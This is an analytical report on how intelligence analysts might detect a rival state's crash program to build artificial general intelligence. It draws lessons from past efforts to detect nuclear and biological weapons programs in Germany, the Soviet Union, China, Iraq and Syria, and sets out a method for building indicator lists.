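# Warning Signs of a Rival State's Crash Program for Artificial General Intelligence

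## What a crash AGI program would be, and what warning means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A crash program is a project that a government gives top political priority, a single chain of command, a deadline, and resources beyond ordinary cost limits. Since 2024, members of Congress and their advisers have asked whether China might launch a crash program for AGI or already have one. Officials in Beijing have reason to ask the same about the United States.

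Detecting a rival's crash AGI program is a job for warning intelligence, which tries to alert leaders to a threat while they still have time to act. Analysts developed its methods to warn of military attacks. They learned which steps an army takes before it crosses a border, watched for those steps, and reported when enough of them appeared. These methods do not suit AGI well, partly because the people who worry about it disagree about what it is.

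### What would count as AGI

In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, required AGI to equal people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An early version of the US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 set a much lower bar, requiring only the potential to match or exceed human intelligence on most cognitive tasks, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Congress kept the term in the final law but dropped the definition. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* gave IBM's definition instead.

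In June 2026, North Carolina congressman Harrigan offered another definition of AGI in a proposed amendment to the following year's defense act. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) sets the threshold at expert-level performance across a wide variety of domains, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber offense, persuasion and self-improvement.

Suppose a Chinese lab trains a model that outperforms most experts at hacking, persuasion and laboratory science but fails at many ordinary office jobs. An analyst using Harrigan's wording could reasonably report that China has AGI, but the same analyst using the commission's wording would report that China does not, and might add that it is years away.

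There is also no obvious event to wait for, like the test of an atomic bomb. Participants in a September 2025 forum at the US Capitol expected AI capabilities to emerge unevenly and piecemeal, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). Speakers there also defined AGI in ways that would lead an analyst to look for different evidence. One described it as millions of programmers limited only by compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models), which makes data centers the thing to watch. Another spoke of "deception machines" that leave governments in a permanent fog, and evidence of those would appear in information operations. A third had in mind a system that greatly speeds up AI research itself, and most of the evidence for that would be inside a lab, where outsiders rarely see it.

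President Trump further complicated the vocabulary on 29 September 2026 by ordering federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in correspondence and other non-statutory documents. He also gave his science adviser 60 days to submit wording for a federal definition, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Researchers have generally reserved "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. A Chinese analyst who counts the phrase in American government documents will find a sudden jump caused by this change in wording.

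One way around the problem is to use several thresholds for AGI instead of one. Harrigan would have the Pentagon define several tiers of AGI and use them to decide what intelligence to collect. The Federation of American Scientists likewise suggests thresholds tied to what a system can do, such as automating research or working alone over long periods. Both proposals help because an analyst can look for evidence of a specific ability, but they leave open which ability should cause alarm.

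### The four marks of a crash program

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had all four marks. In September 1942 the US Army put one officer, Leslie Groves, in charge of it, and he obtained the highest priority rating for scarce materials. At first his deadline was Germany's presumed schedule, because the scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. He spent about $2 billion in the money of the time, without the usual regard for cost. Groves built plants for several ways of making bomb material before anyone knew which would work. Such duplication is hard to justify in a normal budget, but trying them one after another would have taken too long.

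He also kept it secret, to the point that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

Apollo had the same four marks but almost none of the secrecy. In May 1961, President Kennedy announced to Congress the goal of landing a man on the Moon and a deadline of the end of the decade. NASA ran the program, and in April 1962 Kennedy gave it the government's highest national priority. Congress publicly approved the money, about $25 billion in total. The United States wanted prestige from Apollo, which required the world to know about it.

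A government that wanted AGI might hide the effort to avoid theft, sabotage or a matching effort by its rival. Or it might announce the effort to attract researchers and investors, or to impress other states, and hide only the results. So new secrecy rules are worth watching for, but a rival that talks openly about its ambitions may still have a crash program.

The other marks matter more for the definition, and they have to appear together. Many governments call AI a top priority, and many ministries publish targets with dates. Industrial policy (state support meant to build up an industry) often includes both, but it usually doesn't give one person or office the power to order labs to pool their chips and staff, or let programs waste money to save time.

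### What a frontier training effort needs

Knowing what goes into a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) helps show what a crash program would look like from outside.

The first need is chips, because training adjusts a model's internal numbers over and over, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Meta's Llama 3.1, a large model from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on a cluster of more than 16,000 Nvidia H100s. In practice, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so 16,000 of them perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ and would finish the training in around 70 days. A model that needed ten times the compute would occupy the same chips for nearly two years, so a developer in a hurry buys more chips. Because chips differ, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total performance.

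The chips also exchange results constantly during the main training run, so developers link them with very fast connections into a cluster, usually on one campus or a few connected ones. Slower connections are enough for other stages, including much of the work in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. A program could spread that work over many sites, making it harder to detect.

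A crash program would also need a lot of power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, a cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts, more than the average use of 100,000 American homes. That load requires substations, cooling plant and sometimes new generation, and most of this equipment stands outdoors.

The staff are much less visible. A frontier lab depends on a fairly small core of researchers and engineers who have trained very large models before, plus a larger number of people who keep the hardware running and prepare data. The program would also need a lot of money. At $25,000 to $30,000 per H100, the chips in that 100,000-chip cluster would cost $2.5 billion to $3 billion, excluding construction, and researchers use a great deal of compute on experiments that produce nothing useful.

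These figures give a sense of scale but should not serve as thresholds, because better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given result and nobody knows how much AGI would take. A more basic difficulty is that a company wanting to sell AI services needs the same chips, power and people as a government wanting AGI for strategic reasons.

### Indicators, indications and warning

Warning analysts distinguish indicators from indications. An indicator is something an analyst decides in advance to look for because a crash program would probably cause it. An indication is an observation that matches an indicator. Cynthia Grabo, a US government warning analyst for decades, draws this distinction in her handbook *Anticipating Surprise* (2002).

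For example, "the state takes control of several private labs' chips" is an indicator that an analyst might put on a list. If engineers at one Chinese company then complain that they have lost access to their own cluster, the complaint is an indication, and possibly a weak one, since the company may have sold the capacity or fallen behind on its bills. The list needs to come first because an analyst who starts from the complaint, without having committed to what would count as evidence, can fit it to almost any theory.

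A warning is a judgment that a threat is developing, delivered to someone who can act on it. Indications that nobody has interpreted are not a warning, and neither is a correct judgment that the analyst never passes on.

Part of that judgment concerns capability, or what a rival could do, and part concerns intention, or what it has decided to do. Chips and power stations are evidence of capability. Intention is harder to judge, because it may be known only to a few people and can change quickly. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the US intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat assessment of March 2026 that Beijing is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. That aim is an intention, but it is weak evidence of a crash program for AGI, because a country can also seek leadership by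 spreading AI through its factories and ministries. Panelists at the Capitol forum thought China's current approach leaned that way.

Warning that a program exists also differs from warning that it is close to success. Equipment orders, staff transfers and new chains of command can reveal a program, perhaps years before it produces anything. To judge how close it is, an analyst needs to know how well its unreleased models perform, and public comparisons help only a little. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that open Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, but it also quotes Carlos Perez, a security executive, who points out that China also operates models it has not released and that the true gap could be smaller or larger.

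Whether a rival state is running a crash program is a separate judgment from whether AGI is near. A government could pour resources into a crash program and fail, or a private lab could reach AGI without one, and analysts who watched only for state projects would miss it. The two judgments also call for different responses. A government that learns of a rival's program in the program's first year has time for diplomacy and for improving security at its own labs, while one that believes its rival is weeks from success may feel pushed toward drastic action.

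### Who has asked for warning

The best-known American proposal was to start a crash program rather than to watch for one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and it asked the secretary of defense to give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the top priority in defense procurement, which Apollo had also held. The recommendation presumed that another country was racing to AGI, and critics soon objected that the commission had offered little evidence that China was.

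Congress took up the intelligence question a year later. Senator Mike Rounds had introduced a bill in July 2025 for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, provided for a similar body under a broader name. Section 1535 of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the secretary of defense to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and it must meet at least once every three months.

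Most of the committee's duties concern the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI, but two concern adversaries. It must assess where they are heading with AI, "including any pursuit or development by such adversaries of artificial general intelligence", and it must analyze the threat from their use of such systems and develop ways to counter it. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The mandate expires at the end of 2027.

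That is a weak basis for warning. The committee's named members are mostly senior commanders and managers, and only one, the under secretary for intelligence and security, has intelligence as a main responsibility. A single report can estimate China's progress when it is written, but warning requires someone to keep tracking that progress. It is also unclear how far the work has got. The April deadline passed without any readily traceable announcement that the Pentagon had set up the committee, though it could be meeting without publicity.

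Others have proposed tracking progress toward AGI more regularly. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of ideas for the next defense act, included a proposal to add an assessment of progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. Harrigan's June 2026 amendment went further, proposing a dedicated analytical cell under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to continuously monitor the progress of China and other adversaries toward AGI. The cell would draw on classified reporting from the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, write classified assessments at least once a year, and keep a database of Chinese military AI programs, key people, supply chains and likely timelines.

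This comes much closer to a warning office, but it could miss a crash program. Harrigan limited the monitoring to AI "for military and intelligence applications", and the yearly assessments cover topics such as autonomous weapons, electronic warfare and command systems. A Chinese crash program might sit in a civilian ministry or a nominally private company and have no military application until late in its development. The text doesn't explicitly require anyone to assess whether Beijing has decided to start one.

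The amendment has passed only the House. Members adopted it by voice vote in a block of more than fifty amendments, including measures on copper supplies and dietary supplements, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, so its adoption is little evidence of how closely they considered it. The House passed the full bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate had failed eight days earlier, by 50 votes to 46, to open debate on its own version. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft.

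Chinese analysts can read all of this, and some of it should interest them a good deal. The amendment that would set up a cell to watch China would also have the Pentagon assess the value of running its own centralized, highly secure project to develop AGI, including its chain of command, location, staff and defenses against Chinese spies. In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force's name and its leadership by an intelligence official could make it look to Beijing like the start of a state program.

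The public details of the task force don't suggest a crash program. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes a meeting about cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, with plans for labs to notify the government of hacks and other failures. The White House account of the meeting mentions no deadline for AGI and no government command over the labs. Panelists at the Capitol forum were skeptical of calls for a Manhattan Project for AI. A careful analyst in Beijing would have to weigh these facts against the task force's name, and would have no way of knowing what the Americans had left out of the public account.

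## Which past crash weapons programs were detected, and which were missed

Governments have been trying to detect rivals' secret weapons programs since the Second World War, and declassified estimates and official inquiries now show how well they did. In each of the seven cases below, analysts had to judge from outside whether a state was secretly building a weapon. Not all of the cases were crash programs in the full sense, and one program did not exist.

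### Germany's wartime bomb project

The Allies had good reasons to fear a German bomb. German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and by the following summer Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. After occupying Norway in 1940, Germany demanded more heavy water from the plant at Vemork, then the world's main source. Heavy water slows the neutrons inside a reactor, and a reactor can make plutonium for a bomb.

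All of these observations were accurate, but the German effort behind them was small. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research, which several rival groups continued with modest funding. Around the same time, some Manhattan Project scientists thought Germany might be ahead of them.

Some evidence pointed the other way. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist working in Britain, went through German university lecture lists and found most of the country's physicists still teaching their usual subjects. An all-out program would have pulled many of them away. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large program, but General Groves wanted proof, and a team called Alsos followed the advancing armies to get it. Papers the team found in Strasbourg in November 1944 showed that Germany was nowhere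 near a bomb. The following April, Alsos reached an experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, which American scientists had achieved in December 1942.

The heavy water was good evidence that Germany was working on reactors. It was poor evidence of how hard Germany was trying.

### The Soviet and Chinese tests

American analysts were sure that Stalin wanted a bomb, but they misjudged when he would get one and grew more confident in the wrong date over time. In October 1946, the CIA's analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). By July 1948, they called mid-1950 the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 the most probable one (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953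 date three days before President Truman announced the test (Burr, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*).

The analysts' main mistake was to assume that a shortage of high-grade uranium ore, together with Western export controls on equipment, would hold the Soviet program back. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least half uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore containing 1 or 2 percent. But the analysts took their figures for Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys, and they did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

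Analysts had strong evidence that the Soviet uranium program was larger than they believed. A chemical engineer at a plant near Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. Total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity can be used to extract uranium metal from its ore, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. Shipping papers showed that some went to a uranium plant near Moscow, and wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures. The quantities implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts believed that Soviet ore reserves could not support a program of that size, so they discounted the calcium evidence.

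They also based their estimate of the Soviet timetable on the American project. Steury points out that this ignored what the Soviets gained from published American material, espionage, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb could work. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes how two RAND Corporation researchers later established, mostly from ordinary Soviet scientific periodicals held in libraries, that Soviet atomic work had begun at about the same time as America's.

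Satellite photographs from August 1964 showed a Chinese nuclear test site near Lop Nor, in the west of the country, with a 325-foot tower and bunkers and instrument positions going up around it. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) judged that the site could be ready in about two months but that China would not have enough bomb material, so a test would probably come after the end of the year. The only production reactor analysts had found, at Pao-t'ou, appeared to have started too late to supply enough plutonium before mid-1965.

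US analysts recognized that a country would not normally finish a test site without having a device nearly ready, yet they believed China was doing so. They reasoned that China often let the parts of a large program advance at different speeds. They also conceded that there might be another reactor, since they had photographed only about half of the places where one could be.

On 15 October, Chamberlain (1964) withdrew the August judgment on behalf of the CIA's scientific intelligence office in *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*. Analysts had looked again at Pao-t'ou and found that the reactor's power supply was in place by March 1963, so the reactor could have started earlier than they had thought. A test could now come at any time, and China carried one out on 16 October.

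The corrected estimate was also based on a plutonium device. Air Force technical data then showed that the Chinese device contained highly enriched uranium. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, describes how the State Department's intelligence bureau was still trying to work out where the uranium came from more than two weeks later. It had come from a plant at Lanzhou that analysts knew about but considered unfinished. A year before the test, the CIA (1963) had come closer on timing, expecting a test in late 1964 or 1965 if China met a normal number of difficulties. But that forecast also relied on the reactor at Pao-t'ou, which was not the source of the uranium, so its accuracy was partly luck.

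The mistake did limited damage because other people warned of the test. In September the Soviet ambassador told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time, and a China expert at the State Department was confident that a test was near. Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced on 29 September that an explosion might occur soon, although the intelligence agencies had not changed their formal estimate.

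### Iraq's uranium plants and Biopreparat

In November 1990, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq, part of a presidential inquiry into American intelligence, the program discovered after the Gulf War went far beyond what any intelligence organization had assessed. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), written by two members of the inspection teams that uncovered it, puts its workforce at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, and its value at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years.

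Analysts had mostly looked for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Iraq did work on centrifuges, but it made the most progress with calutrons, which send a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field so that lighter and heavier atoms follow different paths. The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project and found them slow and inefficient. American analysts had discounted them for that reason, according to *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. But Iraq had cheap electricity to spare, and modern electronic controls made the machines more reliable. Export controls also did not cover most of the equipment. Iraq ordered large iron parts from Europe unfinished, to avoid suspicion, and completed them at home.

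The main plant, at Tarmiya, was visible from the air, but analysts thought it might make centrifuges or missiles. It had no air defenses or rings of fences, and inspectors learned only later that the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. During the war, an American plane on another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building, and hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment, which confirmed that the site mattered. Inspectors worked out its purpose after they saw its huge power supply and an Iraqi engineer defected. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American target list included two nuclear sites at the start of the air war, and inspectors eventually found more than 20. *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (Reuters, 1991) reports that one of these, Furat, escaped attack because the Pentagon took it for a general industrial plant.

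The error in the forecast date is harder to judge. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. But only 8 of the 70 calutrons planned for Tarmiya's main hall were running when the war began, and Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq could have made all 70 work as designed.

The Soviet Union hid biological weapons work inside a civilian organization. In the early 1970s, around the time it signed the treaty banning such weapons, it founded Biopreparat, which officially developed vaccines and other medical products. Its institutes did some of that medical work, but they also developed weapons from plague, anthrax and smallpox.

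Western governments suspected that Moscow was breaking the treaty, especially after anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. But the dispute was about a military site and revealed little about the civilian institutes. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while visiting Paris. He described a program far bigger than Western services had believed, ten times bigger by one widely repeated figure. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, said it had employed more than 30,000 people.

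### The aluminum tubes

The surprise of 1991 contributed to a false alarm in 2002. US intelligence had learned in 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA concluded were for centrifuges. In October 2002 most agencies agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the program after 1991; the tubes were for 81-millimeter rockets.

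The evidence for rockets had been available before the war. According to the WMD Commission, the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best centrifuge experts, thought rockets more likely. But the Army's conventional weapons specialists thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts also argued that Iraq wanted the tubes made more precisely than a rocket needed. The survey group later traced this demand partly to Iraqi engineers who feared blame for inaccurate rockets and tightened the specifications because they had no time to find the real cause.

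By this point hardly anything could have changed the analysts' minds. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely cover story. When little other evidence turned up, the agency suggested that Iraq was good at hiding things. Analysts in 2002 feared another surprise like the one in 1991, which made them more inclined to believe in a hidden program than to doubt it. American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s were also too high.

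The Energy Department's experts were right to reject the tubes as evidence, but they still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Having rejected the strongest sign, they relied on weaker ones: Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the reassembly of its nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The magnets were probably for missiles, and the reports of a uranium deal with Niger rested on forged documents. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the overall conclusion.

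### The reactor at Al Kibar

Analysts were much more careful about what they concluded from the evidence on Syria. US intelligence had noticed contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists by 2001, and by 2003 it thought the contacts were probably nuclear-related. In 2005 it learned of a joint project somewhere in eastern Syria. It then searched satellite images and found a large building at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates.

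Nobody could tell from satellite images what Syria's covert reactor building was for. Officials explained in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) that it had no visible cooling system, heavy ventilation or large electrical supply, and that Syria had added thin walls and a false roof to disguise its resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building during construction. Analysts matched windows, doors and ducts in the photographs with the satellite images. The interior photographs showed the steel liner of a reactor vessel and a pattern of tubes for fuel and control rods like the one at Yongbyon.

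Syria probably began building its reactor at Al Kibar in 2001. Conclusive evidence of it emerged about six years later, only months before the reactor could have started operating. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007.

The officials told President Bush that the building was a reactor, that North Korea was helping to build it, and that its purpose was to make fuel for nuclear weapons. They had high confidence that it was a reactor and, at the time of the strike, medium confidence that North Koreans were working on it. They had low confidence that it was part of a weapons program because they had little direct evidence. They had found no plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel and no work on a warhead. They still believed it was for weapons because they could see no other sensible use for the plutonium.

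A reporter at the briefing asked whether anyone had told the Israelis about the low rating, which suggests that listeners could easily mistake it for doubt. The White House (2008) said more plainly in its own statement that Syria's rush to bury the evidence had strengthened its confidence that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

### Sorting the errors

The agencies could be right about one part of a program and badly wrong about another.

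| Case | Existence | Date | Technical route | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1939–45 | Right about research, wrong to fear an all-out bomb program | Feared a bomb during the war; Germany had no working reactor by its end | Right about heavy water | Too high until about 1944 |
| Soviet Union, 1949 | Right | Most probable date was almost four years late | Wrongly treated poor ore as a barrier | Too low |
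| China, 1964 | Right | Expected a test after 1964; it came on 16 October | Expected plutonium; the device used enriched uranium | Too low for output at Lanzhou |
| Biopreparat, to 1989 | Suspected a Soviet program but missed most of its civilian side | No comparable forecast | Watched military sites more than civilian institutes | Far too low |
| Iraq, 1990 | Missed the coordinated program | Late 1990s, probably some years too late | Expected centrifuges; calutrons were further along | Far too low |
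| Iraq, 2002 | Wrong: no active program | Expected a bomb by 2010; none was on the way | Took rocket parts for centrifuge parts | Too high |
| Syria, 2007 | Right about the reactor; weapons program unproven | Confirmed it months before possible start-up | Right, thanks to interior photographs | Found no plutonium separation plant |

Outside Iraq, the agencies were broadly right that a program existed. They had more trouble judging its scale and technical route, often because they expected a rival to make the choices the United States would have made. The United States had rich ore and had abandoned calutrons, and earlier nuclear powers had started with plutonium, so analysts did not expect rivals to rely on poor ore, calutrons or enriched uranium. A country that is in a hurry or short of some material may accept a method that others have rejected as wasteful. This matters particularly for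 crash programs, which by definition are run with little regard for cost.

Analysts misjudged Iraq's dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses or serve more than one kind of weapon. They overlooked its purchases in the 1980s and greatly overestimated the significance of its tubes in 2001. An analyst who simply became more suspicious after 1991 would have avoided repeating the first mistake but still made the second.

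Insiders often supplied evidence that technical surveillance could not. Their evidence was decisive on Biopreparat and probably on Al Kibar, and an Iraqi engineer greatly helped the inspectors in 1991. But insiders choose when to come forward, and Pasechnik did so more than fifteen years after Biopreparat was founded. They can also lie, as did a source code-named Curveball, who invented most of what American intelligence thought it knew about mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* reports that David Kay, who led the postwar search in Iraq, partly blamed the intelligence failure on a lack of human agents there. It adds that governments ignored good information from inspectors who were in the country. Analysts similarly discounted the engineer at Bitterfeld, although he was an excellent source.

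These cases don't give a detection rate, because the table can't include programs that nobody has discovered, and there is no way to count them. Biopreparat might have stayed hidden for years longer if Pasechnik had gone home from Paris, and so might Iraq's calutrons if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. The sample also leans toward American failures, because inquiries tend to follow failures, while successful detections often stay classified.

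### What carries over to AI

Analysts could easily repeat these mistakes with AI. Advanced chips could play the role that uranium ore did in 1948. The United States restricts their sale to China, so an American analyst might conclude that the shortage rules out a crash program. But China could use more of the weaker chips, rent or smuggle better ones, or find training methods that need fewer. An analyst who expects one enormous training run on a single campus could also overlook a program that does much of its work elsewhere.

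Analysts' record of detecting that weapons programs existed is less reassuring for AI than it looks, because China and the United States are already known to be developing advanced AI. Analysts have to establish how much of that work the state directs and for what purpose, and they struggled with similar questions in the weapons cases.

Physical evidence is much less useful for detecting an AGI program than it was for detecting nuclear weapons programs. At Al Kibar, officials could rule out other explanations for the building. No power lines left it, so it was not a power station, and there were no pipes for irrigation or water treatment. Once they had photographs of the interior, the only plausible explanation was a reactor for making plutonium. Officials could reason this way because few commercial facilities resemble a weapons plant. But a cluster of 100,000 AI chips could be training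 a commercial chatbot, answering customers' questions, recommending videos or working toward AGI for a government, and photographs from inside would show the same racks of chips in every case.

Suppose a country has 40 clusters of this size and one serves a secret state program. Satellite images confirming a site's size, power supply and cooling would fit all 40, so an analyst relying on them would have a 1 in 40 chance of picking the right one. Most American agencies misjudged the purpose of the aluminum tubes even though the tubes had only one main alternative use.

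Analysts could also have less warning of an AI program. A reactor takes years to build, and analysts can watch the construction. A government that takes over a working commercial cluster could switch the chips to its own project within days without building anything, and the site would look the same from above. Mistakes would also be harder to discover. In 1949 and 1964, American analysts learned from the airborne debris of Soviet and Chinese nuclear tests that their estimates were wrong. AI has no equivalent test, so analysts could go on misjudging a rival's program for years.

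The most useful evidence would show who gives the orders, which jobs run on the chips and who receives the results. Most of it would be in internal records and employees' memories, so AI analysts would probably depend on insiders even more than weapons analysts did. AI analysts may have more insiders to talk to, since engineers at commercial labs change jobs and know people at rival firms. But a former employee may know about only one project, or may have heard the same rumor as everyone else.

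## How to build an indicator list

Analysts need to write an indicator list before the evidence comes in. American intelligence agencies began compiling such lists in about 1948 to detect Soviet preparations for war. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* traces them to early Cold War threats, particularly the Berlin blockade. Her handbook *Anticipating Surprise* draws the items from three kinds of knowledge: logic and long precedent, the rival's doctrine, and the rival's behavior in a recent crisis. She thought theory was no substitute for observing that behavior. Some of the best intelligence on how the Soviet Union mobilized came from watching it prepare to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968.

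Analysts can draw indicators from logic, knowledge of how a government operates, and past cases. A proposed US task force on warning of a Chinese attack on Taiwan could use all three. An invasion is easy to define, it requires ships and troops to cross a strait, and China's exercises around the island show how its forces move. Analysts watching for an AGI crash program have logic and some knowledge of how each government runs large projects, but no confirmed case of a state rushing to build AGI. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no ready-made list of indicators for "general AI" because nobody agreed on the goal and there were no precedents.

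### State the claim and its rivals

"China is developing AGI" is too vague to test, since Chinese labs openly say they want to. A better claim would be: "By 31 December 2027, China's top leadership has ordered a project to build AGI, put one person or body in command, set a deadline, and let the project take chips and staff from other users with little regard for cost." A Chinese analyst could test the same claim about the United States. In either case, the analyst should state which definition of AGI the claim uses.

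The other explanations need equally careful wording. Most of what an outsider sees could come from industrial policy, companies competing for customers, a military AI program with narrower aims, or a government pretending to race. A government might also take control of its labs because it fears accidents or theft, which is easier to overlook. That would bring new commanders, closed sites and travel restrictions, much as a crash program would. But a government worried about accidents would probably slow the largest training runs, while a crash program would speed them up, so the pace of training is worth including on the list.

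Grabo complained that intelligence estimates tended to discuss alternatives in general terms without going through the evidence for each. Agencies often came to joint meetings with their positions already settled. She wanted analysts to check every piece of information against each hypothesis, which is tedious but makes unpopular hypotheses harder to ignore.

### Work backward from what the program needs

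In *Combating Surprise*, an article in the CIA's journal, Batchelder suggests building a forecast from the steps or conditions that would have to come before the event. For a crash program, the analyst can start with its four marks and ask what each would lead people to do.

If the program has top priority, someone has to settle disputes with other users who want the same chips. If it has one chain of command, someone has to issue an order, and lab managers have to hear about it. A deadline puts pressure on contractors to deliver early. Loose cost limits let the program pay for several approaches at once, as General Groves did.

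The next step is to ask who outside the program would notice its effects. Analysts will probably never see the order that hands a company's chips to the state. But outsiders might then see the company delay a product, cancel contracts with its cloud customers or give investors an odd explanation. Grabo recommended similar detail for war preparations. Her lists might replace "mobilization of manpower" with a dozen separate actions. She also kept items that collectors would probably never observe, in case a source unexpectedly turned up.

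Each indicator needs a threshold and a date so that analysts can tell whether it has been met. "More secrecy at Chinese labs" is too vague, because someone will always think it is true. A better indicator is "At least three of the ten labs that published most in 2025 publish nothing on training methods between January and June 2027," which analysts can check in July. If only two labs publish nothing on training methods, the analyst should record a near miss and not lower the threshold.

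### Rate each item

The most important rating is diagnosticity, which is how well an indication separates one explanation from the others. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer who did much to spread the idea among analysts, used the example of a fever, which is good evidence that someone is ill but poor evidence of which illness. A new 400-megawatt data center has low diagnosticity because a crash program and a cloud company would both have a use for one. An order placing four competing labs under one official has much higher diagnosticity because few of the other explanations would account for it.

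An item with low diagnosticity can still show analysts where to look. In 1962 the Soviet Union built anti-aircraft missile sites in western Cuba, which could have been meant only to defend the island from an American invasion. *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a CIA training guide for analysts, recounts how the agency's director, John McCone, reasoned that the sites were there to protect nuclear missiles. He was right, although the sites alone could not have proved it.

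Other indicators matter mainly when they are missing, as Peierls's search of German lecture lists showed. If a crash program would almost certainly produce a particular sign, and analysts have looked properly and not found it, that is evidence that no such program exists.

Lead time is the interval between the first usable sign and the event. Orders for chips and electrical equipment might come years before a program succeeds, while a government could take over an existing cluster within days. Estimates of lead time should stay rough. American agencies once sorted their indicators into long-, medium- and short-range groups, but Grabo explains that most lists dropped the practice because lead times varied so much from one crisis to another. Some Soviet units mobilized for Czechoslovakia in early May 1968, more than three months before the invasion, but in Hungary in 1956 the Soviets compressed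 all their preparations into a few days.

The last two ratings are ease of collection and ease of faking. Speeches are easy to collect, but a leader can easily fake ambition in them. Large payments for early delivery of electrical transformers are much harder to find, but few governments would make them just to fool an analyst. A rival can also hide a real program. The CIA guide warns that even simple deceptions, such as lying about the purpose of preparations or calling them routine, often work. For example, a government could describe a secret program's cluster as a national research cloud.

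Some analysts also put numbers on diagnosticity, but high, medium and low are enough for building the list.

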